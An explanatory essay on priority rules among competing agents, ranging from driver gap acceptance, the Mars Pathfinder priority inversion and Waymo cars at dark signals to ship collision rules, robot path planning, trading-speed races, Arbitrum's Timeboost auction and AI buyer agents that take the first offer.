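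Some evidence suggests that drivers accept smaller gaps after longer waits. *Left-Turn Gap Acceptance Behavior of Tee Type of Unsignalized Intersection* finds this pattern in 1,216 left turns at 11 T-junctions, though only some drivers change their behaviour. *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences* (2025) cites earlier models in which the critical gap depends on the waiting time or on the number of gaps already rejected.

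Li and colleagues got a less clear result from in-car cameras and sensors, which recorded 466 trips through 60 T-junctions in Washington State and North Carolina. In their main regression, which covers 785 gaps of 2 to 12 seconds, each extra second of waiting was associated with about 2.5 percent lower odds that a driver would accept a gap. Yet they report in their summary that waits of more than 9 seconds tended to make acceptance more likely. Drivers who waited longer did accept slightly shorter gaps, but waiting time explained only about 4 percent of the variation in gap length.

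Li and colleagues suggest that cautious drivers may reject more gaps and therefore wait longer. This would make long waits look like a cause of caution and could hide a real loss of patience. A better test is whether the same driver rejects a gap and later accepts a smaller one. The standard method for estimating critical gaps cannot be used for this test because it assumes that drivers never do this. Troutbeck and Brilon explain that when a driver does, analysts class the driver as inattentive and lower the rejected gap in the data to just below the accepted one.

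Waiting probably makes some drivers take smaller gaps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A smaller gap is also not always more dangerous, since a driver who has watched the traffic for a while may judge gaps better. An automated car with a fixed critical gap would not start accepting smaller gaps as it waited. At 2,400 cars an hour, it would wait nearly two minutes on average for each usable gap.

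### A proof that counts turns

The safety proof for one automated-car traffic protocol depends directly on how often the cars act. The cars drive on a grid, and time advances in turns. In each turn, a car ahead moves before the cars behind it, which can then respond. If two cars have conflicting plans and neither is ahead, the one that has gone longer without progress has priority, and identity numbers break ties.

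Every car must also keep a backup plan of braking as hard as it can in its own lane. It may make a move only if the move causes no collision and keeps every car's backup plan safe. The proof is by induction. If all backup plans are safe at the start of a turn, every car has at least one permitted move, because it can brake. Permitted moves keep all the backup plans safe, so the next turn starts in the same condition. Simulated cars had no collisions in a hundred runs on each of three maps.

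Suppose one car moves twice per turn. Cars in these simulations travel at most three squares per turn and can change speed by one square per turn. Car A, travelling at full speed, pulls into square 10 of a lane, and car B follows at full speed in the same lane, from square 5 to square 8. This is safe if each car moves once per turn, because if both then brake, A stops at square 13 and B at square 11. But if B moves again before A's next turn, it hits A even if it brakes, because its second move still takes it two squares, to square 10, where A still is.

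The proof fails even if B checked the road before both moves, because A's position was safe only on the assumption that A would move before B moved again. The protocol also has each car consider only other cars close enough to interfere. It calculates that distance from a single move plus braking, so a car that moves twice can arrive from beyond it.

The extra moves would also distort priority. Each car counts the moves on which it could make no progress, and the car with the highest count gets priority. The counter is meant to prevent starvation, but a car that acts twice per turn would raise its count twice as fast and go ahead of cars that had waited just as long. Counting turns instead of moves would fix the counter. The fast car would also have to wait for the next turn before moving again to restore the safety proof.

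### The Mars Pathfinder resets

In the examples so far, the agent with priority at least gets what it needs. Under priority inversion it doesn't, because it is waiting for something a low-priority agent holds, and agents ranked between the two keep the low-priority agent from finishing.

This happened on NASA's Mars Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997. Glenn Reeves, who led its software team, described it in *What really happened on Mars* (Reeves, 1997). A single processor ran all the tasks by fixed priority and exchanged data with the instruments every eighth of a second. The highest-priority task set up each exchange, and the third-highest distributed the incoming data. A weather task had a much lower priority than both.

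The weather task took a lock on a shared internal list. Before it could release the lock, several medium-priority tasks interrupted it. The distribution task then needed the same lock and had to wait. The medium-priority tasks did not need the lock, so they kept running, and the weather task got no time to release it. When the top-ranked task ran to prepare the next cycle, it detected that the distribution task had not finished, and the software reset the computer. The spacecraft kept the data it had already collected but did not carry out the rest of that day's planned activities until the next day.

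The inversion was a design flaw that appeared under a higher workload than the team had tested. According to Reeves, it occurred only when the weather instrument was collecting data and the medium-priority tasks were heavily loaded. Data rates from the surface were higher than the team had expected, which allowed proportionally more scientific work. Before launch, the engineers had tested up to what they considered the best case. They had seen the problem before landing, but could not reproduce it and were concentrating on the landing software.

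Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky described the remedy, priority inheritance, in a 1990 paper that Jones and Reeves (1997) credit. A low-priority task temporarily runs at a higher priority while it holds a lock that a higher-priority task needs. Medium-priority tasks then cannot interrupt it, so it finishes with the lock and returns to its original priority.

In the earlier example, suppose the low-priority agent needs to hold a lock for one more unit when the high-priority agent asks for it, and a medium-priority agent has 6 units of work. Without inheritance, the high-priority agent waits 7 units, finishes at 9 and misses its deadline at 5. With inheritance, it waits one unit and finishes at 3, but the medium-priority agent has to wait for a lock that it doesn't use.

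On Pathfinder, the team could turn on inheritance by changing one setting, but the setting applied to every lock of the same kind. Wind River, which made the software, had left inheritance off by default to improve performance. It concluded that the slowdown would be minimal, and that nothing else would change as long as only one task waited for any given input. Reeves's team confirmed through analysis and extensive tests that the other locks would still work properly, then sent the change to Mars.

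### Limits and reserves

A rate limit can restrain an agent that makes too many requests, if the scheduler enforces it rather than relying on the agent to hold back. Priority inheritance does not address this problem. In the worked case, the scheduler could require at least 5 units between the requests it accepts from the high-priority agent. The low-priority agent would then finish at 8 again, however often the high-priority agent made requests.

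If the high-priority agent really has work every 2.5 units, the limit means that half of its requests go into an ever-growing queue or get no service. The processor is also idle a fifth of the time, because the limit holds requests back even when no other agent needs the processor. A simple limit also delays emergency requests just as it delays routine ones.

Reserved capacity protects the low-priority agent more directly. The scheduler could reserve 2 of every 5 units for it, enough to complete its 4 units of work within 10. The high-priority agent could use the other 3, leaving less idle time than under the rate limit, but it would no longer always go first. At its original rate, it might wait up to 2 units and finish after 4, still within its limit of 5. If the scheduler instead reserved a single block of 4 units in every 10, the high-priority agent could finish after 6 and be late.

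A traffic light similarly reserves time for the minor road, so drivers on the major road have to stop even when they would otherwise have priority. Neither a limit nor a reserve adds capacity. If the agents need 120 percent of the processor's time, at least one agent will get less time than it needs, and the designer can only choose which.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

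Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars' priority rule is to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that they occasionally request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed. The delayed responses added to the congestion in some places. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment. They had worked in smaller power cuts, and the company said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

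Requests that are normally rare can arrive together when they have a common cause. Suppose 100 cars each request one check an hour, and a single reviewer takes 20 seconds per check. The reviewer has about 33 minutes of work per hour, which is manageable if the requests are spread out. If all 100 cars ask within ten minutes, the last one waits about 23 minutes, even though the hourly average is the same.

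This explanation comes from Waymo, which gave no figures for the number of requests or the length of the delays. It named the scale of the power cut and the number of failed signals as the main causes of the gridlock, so its account does not show how much its cars contributed. During the power cut, Waymo paused the service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves, which limited how many were on the road at once.

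For the longer term, Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". If the update works as intended, fewer cars will wait for an answer, but more will cross without a second check.

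## Does a fixed order still work when many agents meet at once?

Most of the priority rules described so far apply to two agents at a time. Faster agents meet others more often, so a third agent is more likely to arrive before two others finish passing.

Suppose a robot crosses an open floor and has a conflict whenever another robot comes within *r* metres. Relative to the other robots, it sweeps out a strip 2*r* wide, and the strip grows at the relative speed *v*. If there are *n* robots per square metre, then:

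conflicts per second = 2*rnv*

With one robot per 100 square metres, a conflict distance of 1 metre and a relative speed of 1 m/s, a robot has a conflict every 50 seconds on average. If it takes 10 seconds to resolve one, an average of 0.2 new conflicts arise in that time. If conflicts arrive at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 percent. If all the robots move twice as fast and still take 10 seconds, the average rises to 0.4 and the chance to 33 percent. Putting twice as many robots on the same floor has the same effect.

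These figures depend on each conflict taking 10 seconds to resolve. If robots that move twice as fast also resolve conflicts in half the time, the chance of a new conflict stays at 18 percent. Speed causes crowding when some part of the process does not get faster, such as a network delay or a check by a human. With the same brakes, a robot even needs twice as long to stop from twice the speed. If the resolution time doubled along with the speed, the chance would be 55 percent.

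A single robot that doubles its speed while the others keep theirs has about 67 percent more conflicts, not twice as many, because the others' movement was already causing some of them. The formula also assumes that robots are spread evenly, so it underestimates crowding at doors and junctions, where they cluster.

### Hold course for one ship, turn for another

The international rules for preventing collisions at sea, known as COLREGS, assign duties to pairs of vessels. A vessel being overtaken must hold its course and speed. A vessel must turn right to give way to another crossing from its right. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a ship in both situations at once, which has to hold its course for one vessel and turn for the other. The rules put avoiding a collision above strict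 compliance, but they don't specify which duty the ship should break.

This contradiction can arise only when vessels travel at different speeds, because vessels at the same speed never overtake each other. In the simulated version, the overtaking vessel travels at 11 m/s and the other two at 5 m/s.

Three ships can also have conflicting duties without any overtaking. If they approach one another in a triangle, each must turn for the ship on its right and hold its course for the ship on its left. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots deadlocked for the same reason under naive versions of "give way to whoever comes from your right".

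### A ranking with gaps

A complete ranking of duties would settle which one to break, but the sea rules contain only part of such a ranking. Lercher and colleagues therefore work with a partial order, in which some duties have no rank relative to each other. Avoiding collisions comes first. Giving way and standing on both rank below it, with no order between them. From this, their software builds a game for an encounter between any number of ships:

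1. Each ship receives three scores for every other ship, one for collisions, one for its duty to give way and one for its duty to stand on. Full compliance scores zero and worse breaches score lower. In an encounter of four ships, each ship has nine scores.
2. Each ship has a list of trajectories that it is physically able to follow, with different turns and speeds.
3. The software compares a ship's trajectories while the other ships keep theirs. One trajectory is better than another if it improves at least one score, and if every score it worsens ranks below a score it improves. If it improves giving way but worsens standing on, it is neither better nor worse.
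4. The software looks for combinations in which no ship has a better trajectory available, given what the others are doing. Game theorists call such a combination a Nash equilibrium.

There are usually several equilibria, so a public formula picks one. It minimizes the severity of collisions first and of other breaches second.

Shipowners can add their own goals, such as a short route, if these rank below the legal duties. Lercher and colleagues prove that such goals can remove equilibria but never add any, so a private goal cannot make an unlawful outcome acceptable. In the triangle, there were 102 equilibria under the law alone, and 17 remained after adding the goal of reaching each ship's destination by a short route.

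A regulator can fill gaps in the ranking the same way. When the researchers ranked duties toward a fishing vessel above those toward ordinary powered vessels, the number of lawful equilibria in another version of the triangle fell from 92 to 50. In each of the 42 that disappeared, a powered vessel had failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

### Seven encounters

The researchers tested the method in seven simulated encounters. No ships collided in the chosen solutions, but most of the solutions broke some duties.

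| Encounter | Ships | Duties broken |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | None |
| Crossing, one ship fishing | 2 | None |
| Triangle | 3 | 3 to stand on |
| Triangle, one ship fishing | 3 | 1 to stand on |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 to stand on |
| Ships of several types | 4 | 3 to stand on, 2 to give way |
| "Gauntlet" | 4 | 1 to stand on, 1 to give way |

In the plain triangle, all three ships turned right. In the encounter with the overtaking vessel, every ship that had to give way did so.

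For each of the thirteen breaches, the software checked whether the ship had a trajectory that would reduce the breach without worsening anything of higher or unranked importance. It found none, and Lercher and colleagues certify all thirteen as forced by the legal ranking. But any equilibrium would pass this check, because the method defines such a trajectory as better, and a combination in which a ship has a better trajectory is not an equilibrium. The check therefore confirms that the software calculated the equilibria correctly, but it doesn't show that a court would excuse the breaches.

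The same comparison is more informative about a ship that ignores the method. In four further tests, one ship sailed straight for its destination at full speed. An auditor with only public information could identify that ship in three of the tests. In the fourth, the ship's duties required it to sail straight ahead anyway, so there was no breach to detect. According to the paper's abstract, the method identified defectors in all tested cases, which is true only if the ship in the fourth test doesn't count as a defector.

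This method could not yet run on a fast ship. Each ship commits to a complete trajectory before the encounter begins, and the software checks every combination. In the triangle, three ships with 41 trajectories each produce 68,921 combinations. A fourth ship with as many would raise that to 2.8 million. The ships also needed between 22 and 271 messages to exchange proposals when they shared every equilibrium they found. Passing around a single plan, with each ship improving its own part, took 11 to 18 messages on average but sometimes led to a solution with worse breaches. Lercher and colleagues acknowledge that real vessels would need faster solvers and would have to recalculate as the encounter develops. A breach that is "forced" with 41 trajectories might also be avoidable if the ships had more to choose from.

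### Planning one robot at a time

Checking all combinations quickly becomes impractical for robots too. Four robots on a floor of 100 squares can be arranged in nearly 100 million ways. Prioritized planning, which Moraes and colleagues trace to Erdmann and Lozano-Pérez in 1987, avoids most of this checking by planning for the robots in a fixed order. The highest-ranked robot plans its best path as if it were alone. Each robot after it plans around all the higher-ranked robots, treating them as obstacles whose positions at every moment are known. Four robots then need four searches, each over 100 squares at successive times.

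The order can determine whether the search succeeds. Suppose a corridor has five squares, numbered 1 to 5, with a side bay next to square 4. Robot A has to get from square 1 to square 5, and robot B from square 5 to square 1. Both move one square per second.

If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches square 4 after three seconds. B moves to square 4 and is in the bay after two seconds, where it lets A pass before driving to square 1. If B plans first, it drives straight to square 1. A would have to reach the bay before meeting B, but the bay is four moves away and B reaches square 4 after one second. The planner finds no path for A and reports failure, although the robots could pass each other if B used the bay.

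Now suppose A moves at two squares per second. If A plans first, it reaches square 4 after 1.5 seconds, when B is only halfway into the bay, so the order that worked before now fails. The opposite order fails too, because B still gets to square 4 before A. Waiting one second would solve the problem for A, but in prioritized planning the highest-ranked robot never waits.

### When any order works

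In layouts that roboticists call well-formed, prioritized planning succeeds whatever the order. In such a layout, every robot has a route from its start to its goal that avoids all the other robots' starts and goals, and it can wait at its start for as long as necessary. Each robot must also plan around the starts of all lower-ranked robots, so that it doesn't run into them while they wait. At worst, a robot can then stay at its start until all higher-ranked robots have parked at their goals, and then take its clear route. The corridor is not well-formed because A's goal is B's start. A warehouse can meet the condition by putting parking places off the main aisles.

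The argument holds at any speed, but it guarantees only that everyone arrives eventually. If twenty robots each have a 30-second trip, the last one might need ten minutes. The argument also requires a fixed set of robots. If new high-ranked robots keep appearing, a low-ranked one may wait at its starting point forever.

The robots also have to follow their paths on time, because one that runs ahead of its timetable may enter a square before another has left it. It is safer to treat the plan as a sequence, so that a robot enters square 4 once the other robot has left it rather than at 3 seconds. This preserves the order even if a robot is faster or slower than planned, as long as each can tell when the other has passed.

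### Changing the order on the way

Designers usually respond to these failures by letting priorities change. *Collision avoidance and path finding in a robotic mobile fulfillment system* (Kokhahi and Kurz, 2025) reviews the priority rules for warehouse vehicles. Many researchers use preset rules, such as putting the earliest arrival or the loaded vehicle first. Others compute priority from several factors. One formula combines a robot's task, whether it is carrying a rack, its estimated travel time and the time it has already spent on the task.

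A new ranking alone does not help if the lower-ranked robot is in the way. Kokhahi and Kurz recommend waiting when two paths cross, but a vehicle that blocks another may have to move to a neighbouring square or take a different route. In their model, vehicles always travel at 1 m/s and speed up or slow down instantly.

Priority inheritance with backtracking moves robots out of each other's way, planning one step at a time. The highest-ranked robot picks the neighbouring square closest to its goal. If a lower-ranked robot is there, that robot inherits the higher rank for this step, much as the low-priority task did on Mars Pathfinder after the repair, and picks a square to move to. It may displace a third robot, which inherits the rank in turn. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, it reports this to the robot displacing it, which then tries its next-best square. A robot's rank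 rises with every step until it reaches its goal and then drops, so others get their turn.

With this method, every robot eventually reaches its goal if any two neighbouring squares are part of a loop. The corridor doesn't meet this condition because it has dead ends. If B has the higher rank, it pushes A back into square 1, which is B's goal, and A can't get out. Both robots' ranks keep rising at the same rate, so B always outranks A and neither robot reaches its goal.

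All the robots must move in step, and they have to finish exchanging messages before each move. In a line of ten robots, a request passes through nine links and the answer passes back through them. If each message takes 50 milliseconds, the round trip takes 0.9 seconds, just short enough for robots that move once per second. If the robots move twice per second, they have to start moving before the answer arrives.

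### Robots that talk it over

*FACA* (Singh and Chandra, 2025) lets robots renegotiate priorities in ordinary language. When two robots are about to come too close, each uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to exchange messages about its mission until they agree on who goes first. In one example, a robot carrying a patient is 3.1 km from the hospital and another carrying a ventilator is 5.8 km away, and the one with the ventilator yields. The steering software then makes the robots circle around each other, with the lower-priority robot making the larger detour.

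In Singh and Chandra's simulations, four or eight robots crossed a circular arena 100 metres wide, and their priorities changed on the way. With dialogue, they arrived in the order of their final priorities in all 100 runs, and without it they never did. But the robots without dialogue had no way of learning the new priorities, so the result shows that robots need to know the current ranking. They could also learn it if each robot broadcast its priority as a single number, which Singh and Chandra did not test.

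The effect of dialogue on travel time was mixed. The researchers also ran it with two standard steering methods. A potential field pulls robots toward their goals and pushes them away from obstacles, and model predictive control repeatedly computes the best path for the next few moments. These are the average times to reach the goal through a narrow gap:

| Steering method | 4 robots, no dialogue | 4 robots, dialogue | 8 robots, no dialogue | 8 robots, dialogue |
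|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACA | 2.95 s | 2.88 s | 3.00 s | 3.13 s |
| Potential field | 12.50 s | 9.80 s | 12.50 s | 12.43 s |
| Model predictive control | 4.76 s | 7.92 s | 7.78 s | 10.51 s |

In the arena with a wall and a narrow gap, dialogue made almost no difference to FACA's time and slowed model predictive control considerably. In an arena without obstacles, dialogue cut FACA's time for four robots from 8.79 to 2.51 seconds. That comparison is hard to trust, because it implies that robots without dialogue took three times as long to cross the empty arena as the one with obstacles. The paper doesn't explain this.

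The speeds are a bigger problem. A robot that crosses 100 metres in 2.5 seconds travels at 40 m/s, or 144 km/h. If each of the four messages in the example conversation took half a second to write, the robot would cover 80 metres before it knew who had priority. Singh and Chandra report no delay for the dialogue and assume the robots are honest about their missions. They also treat robots as points, but the average closest distance between FACA robots at the gap was around 20 centimetres, so robots wider than that would often have hit each other.

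### Fixed and changing priority side by side

Moraes and colleagues compare fixed and changing priority more directly in their simulations. Their own method gives priority to the robot carrying a load, and also takes into account the position of its arm, obstacles and predicted conflicts. It succeeded in all 300 trials, while the fixed rule worked only at the intersection and succeeded in 100 of 300.

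Changing priority explains little of this difference. On the blocked path, the new method won because it could choose a recovery route, an option the researchers had not given the fixed rule. The remaining case is the narrow aisle, which the robots got through in 31 seconds with the new method. The paper doesn't explain why, under the fixed rule, Robot 2 could not follow once Robot 1 had passed, so even this result may depend on how the researchers programmed the waiting.

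A fairer test would give both methods the same recovery routes and waiting points and vary only the priority rule. It would also vary the robots' speed, which Moraes and colleagues did not do, and add a delay before each robot learns what the other is carrying. The simulator supplied the robots' positions, but real robots would have to measure and communicate them. The researchers leave the comparison with real robots to future work.

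### An order that nobody assigns

Robots can also form an order without ranks or messages. In the method of Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard (2026), in *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, each robot stays on its path and changes only its speed. It measures the positions and velocities of nearby robots and predicts when each will enter and leave the stretch where their paths come too close. A number *z* then determines whether it speeds up (above zero) or slows down (below zero):

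*τ* d*z*/d*t* = −*ρz* + tanh(*uh*)

The evidence *h* is positive if the robot is on course to arrive first and negative if later, with urgent conflicts counting more. Tanh keeps the effect of the evidence between −1 and 1. The term −*ρz* pulls the robot back to its normal speed, *τ* sets how quickly it responds, and *u* is the robot's attention, which grows as *z* moves away from zero.

If two robots would arrive at exactly the same time, *h* and *z* are both zero and neither changes speed. But if one gets slightly ahead, it speeds up and the other slows down, which widens the gap and strengthens the evidence. In an urgent conflict, this feedback is stronger than the pull back to normal speed, so even a tiny difference grows until it is settled which robot goes first. When the conflict is over, *h* fades and both return to their normal speeds.

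Sinhmar and colleagues tested the method in 250 simulations with 4 to 32 robots. Every robot reached its goal and kept a safe distance. None of the four methods they compared it with achieved both. Those four didn't include a fixed priority rule, so the simulations don't show whether one would have done worse.

They also tested six real robots moving at about 0.2 m/s. In two trials where each robot's starting position differed by at most 2.5 centimetres, one robot went first in one trial and last in the other. Nobody could have predicted which robot would go first. The robots didn't exchange messages, but they received their positions from a motion-capture system in the room, which is probably more accurate than the sensors a robot would carry elsewhere.

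The proof that the robots always get through applies only if all of them use the method and their paths cross at an angle, because two robots that meet head-on cannot pass by changing speed. The order also has to form long before any robot reaches the contested stretch, so faster robots need to see farther or respond sooner. Paths that cross at a shallow angle make this harder, since the contested stretch is twice as long at 30 degrees as at 90.

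The proof's time limit for a group to settle on an order also holds only if no new conflict joins the group during that time. If each of ten robots averages 0.2 new conflicts with outsiders in that period, the chance that none occurs is 14 percent. At twice the speed and the same settling time, the chance falls to 2 percent. According to Sinhmar and colleagues, the robots stay safe while they adapt to newcomers. But the guarantee that every robot gets through requires a finite number of conflicts, and in continuous traffic new ones may keep arriving.

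## What happens to first come, first served when agents race?

Order of arrival is a sensible way to rank slow agents. Customers reach a shop counter seconds or minutes apart, so the one at the front has usually waited longest, and walking faster gains a place or two at most. But if many agents are waiting for the same event and can all react within microseconds (millionths of a second), they arrive almost together. Their order then depends on who has the fastest equipment, which gives them a reason to spend money on speed.

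Such a race can make a priority rule unfair or wasteful without making it unsafe. If the fastest customer always gets the last loaf, the rule is unfair to the others, but the shop still sells the loaf only once.

### Microseconds on the stock exchange

Most stock exchanges use price-time priority. An exchange matches an incoming order to buy with the cheapest offer to sell, and if several offers have the same price, the earliest goes first. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

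Suppose a dealer offers a share at £10.00, and public news then makes it worth £10.05. The dealer sends a message to cancel the offer, and traders A and B each send a message to buy. If A's message arrives first, A gains 5 pence at the dealer's expense, which traders call sniping. If the dealer's message arrives first, nobody gains. All three saw the same news and knew what to do, so the outcome depends only on speed.

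Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the market for this. Even if all traders see the news at the same instant and have the same technology, one message has to be first, and its sender profits. Traders therefore keep paying to be slightly faster than their rivals, however fast they already are. Dealers charge everyone a little more to cover their losses from sniping. The first come, first served rule dates from when humans did the trading and nobody could exploit a lead of a few microseconds. Budish and colleagues wrote in a letter to the US regulator that continuous markets "implicitly assume that computers and communications are infinitely fast".

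Races are hard to count because ordinary market records show who won but not who lost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this with London Stock Exchange data that included failed messages, such as attempts to buy a share that had already been sold and cancellations that came too late. The data covered 350 large UK companies over nine weeks in 2015. A summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, puts the sample at 2.2 billion messages.

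Shares in each of the hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume in these shares, or 44 percent when counting races that lasted up to 3 milliseconds. Six firms together won 82 percent of the races. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner's trade was at a loss one second later.

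Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost other trading about 53 pence per £10,000 traded, and they put the worldwide total for shares at around $5 billion a year. They calculate that without the races, investors would pay about 17 percent less for being able to trade immediately, if dealers passed on the savings.

In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. At these speeds, the exchange cannot consistently apply first come, first served. It still sells each share only once, so the races reduce fairness and efficiency but not safety.

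### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and process them together in an auction with a single price. In the example, the dealer would have until the end of the interval to cancel, and being 10 microseconds slower than A would rarely matter. If the dealer failed to cancel, A and B would have to compete on price. If A bid £10.04 and B bid £10.03, A would get the share at a price between the two, and most of the 5 pence would go to the dealer. To win, B would have to bid more, because sending the same bid sooner would not help.

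Speed still matters at the end of the interval. If A is 10 microseconds faster than the others, A has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds in which A can still act. With an interval of 100 milliseconds, one news event in 10,000 arrives in that window. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, suggests a shorter interval of 10 milliseconds, which raises the share to one in 1,000.

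One objection to batches is that they make everyone wait, by 50 milliseconds on average if the interval is 100. The delay hardly matters to someone saving for a pension, but it matters more to a trader who wants to buy a share on one exchange and sell a related product on another, because the second price can change before the first exchange holds its auction. If only one exchange adopted batches, it might therefore lose customers to rivals that trade continuously. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues that trade the same US shares.

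Romero (2015) reports in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* that defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and makes it easier to find someone to trade with. Some of that benefit might be lost if batches made fast trading less profitable. Aquilina and colleagues agree that electronic trading made markets cheaper to use, but most of the fall in costs came before the late 2000s, and firms were not yet competing over microseconds then. This weakens the objection to batches but does not refute it, because the London data come from an exchange that trades continuously and cannot show what dealers would do under batches.

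Exchanges also have a financial reason to keep the present design. According to a summary of a talk by Budish from the investment firm a16z crypto, modern exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than trading fees.

### An auction for a head start

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, began selling priority in April 2025. Until then, its sequencer, the single computer that puts transactions in order, used order of arrival, and traders raced to exploit price differences between Arbitrum and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges.

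Under the new system, called Timeboost, bidders have 45 seconds to submit sealed bids for priority during the following minute. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, the sequencer processes the winner's transactions immediately and holds everyone else's for 200 milliseconds, so the winner beats any rival whose message arrived less than 200 milliseconds earlier. The sequencer still processes the delayed transactions in order of arrival, and does the same for all transactions if nobody bids above the minimum price.

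In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) analysed 494,608 of these auctions up to April 2026. Three of the 32 winners won 99.74 percent of them. Two of the three, Selini Capital and Wintermute, are trading firms, and the third, Kairos, buys the head start and resells it. Winners used the fast lane in only about 11 percent of the blocks (the batches in which the network records transactions) during their minute, so everyone else often waited while nobody was using it.

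The auction did turn part of the profit from speed into revenue for the organization that governs Arbitrum, about $7.1 million in the first year. Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025), in *TimeBoost*, estimate that in August 2025 Wintermute made $578,000 from its trades in the fast lane and paid $342,000 for access, while Selini made $496,000 and paid $237,000. The true gains were probably lower, because the estimates assume that the firms could resell at the average market price. Bids predicted profit poorly over the next minute but much better over half an hour. The firms could apparently tell when a busy period had begun, but not which minute would be most profitable.

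This revenue depended on the two firms bidding against each other. From 12 February 2026, both bid much less or not at all, and bought access to the fast lane from Kairos instead. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues found in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution* (2026) that the price paid fell from 62.7 to 14.8 percent of the top bid, while the firms' estimated trading profits stayed about the same. Arbitrum raised its minimum price on 18 February, found no buyers for a time, and lowered it a week later. The researchers consider weaker competition the best explanation, but they do not claim that the firms made an agreement. The firms' payments to Kairos are private, so outsiders cannot tell who kept the money Arbitrum lost.

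Arbitrum also wanted fewer failed transactions, which waste space on the network. They are common in a race because a trade fails if someone else has already taken the opportunity. About 30 percent of transactions in the fast lane failed, and Messias and Ferreira Torres conclude that Timeboost did not reduce spam. But they also found that the share of all Arbitrum transactions that failed fell from 13.8 percent before the launch to 12.6 percent after it. Öz and colleagues cite another study that found a decrease. The 30 percent figure would be more informative alongside the same traders' failure rate before the launch, and the overall fall may have causes other than Timeboost.

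A failed transaction changes nothing on the blockchain except for its fee, so these failures mostly reduce efficiency. They could also threaten liveness. Messias and Ferreira Torres found that failed transactions could go through Kairos without Kairos being paid, so an attacker might cheaply fill the front of each block with deliberate failures and keep other traders out.

### Reserving a place in an intersection

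*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) describes a reservation scheme for automated cars in which "first come" refers to the order in which requests arrive. Dresner and Stone designed the scheme because existing traffic rules allow for slow human reactions, for example with a pause between one green light and the next.

A car sends its expected arrival time, speed and size to a program at the intersection. The program divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them. If every tile on the path is free when the car would occupy it, the program reserves them. Otherwise, it rejects the request. Suppose car A has reserved a tile from 8.0 to 8.5 seconds from now, and car B asks for the same tile from 8.3 to 8.8. B has to slow down and ask for a later time. If B had asked first, A would have had to wait, but in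 either case only one car would be in the tile at a time.

A race for reservations can be unfair without causing a collision. Suppose cars A and B are both waiting for a slot that a third car cancels. If A repeats its request every 10 milliseconds and B every second, B gets the slot only about once in 200 times. The program could prevent this by limiting how often each car may send a request, or by collecting requests for one second before choosing.

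The scheme becomes unsafe when a car breaks down. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone (2008) simulated a car that suddenly stopped in a busy intersection with six lanes in each direction. Over 70 cars crashed within a minute on average. The cars had to ignore their sensors and rely on their reservations, because the scheme lets cars pass so close together that a normal crossing looks like an imminent collision.

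Dresner and Stone then added two safety measures. The program stopped granting reservations as soon as it detected the crash, and it sent all cars a message to stay out of the intersection if they could and to brake if they were about to hit something. When every car received the message, more than 60 percent of incidents involved only the car that had broken down. When none did, an average of about 3.25 cars crashed. In these simulations, the program detected the crash immediately. Traffic in the test was ten cars per second, so each second of delay would let about ten more cars arrive.

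Dresner and Stone's reservation system caused less delay than traffic lights, but serving cars in order of arrival can be slower than using a light. Suppose cars from the same road can cross 2 seconds apart, but a car from the other road must wait 3 seconds after the previous car for the intersection to clear. If cars arrive alternately from the two roads, serving them in order lets 1,200 through an hour. A traffic light that lets 20 cars from one road pass before switching to the other can handle about 1,750. If 1,500 cars arrive an hour, the light can handle them all, while the queue for reservations grows by 300 cars every hour.

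The comparison depends on the 3 seconds between roads. Automated cars that cross at full speed with small margins may need less than 2 seconds, in which case first come, first served has no such disadvantage. But small margins are also why one broken-down car led to so many crashes.

### AI buyers that take the first offer

Agents can also gain from being fast where no rule gives priority to whoever comes first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers told it to find the lowest-priced offer that met all the customer's requirements, and it was free to wait and compare offers.

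Most agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for a fast reply, but that overstates the mildest case. When GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, it took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, or 4.5 times as often. The order of the search results had much less effect, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1 picked businesses almost evenly from all three positions.

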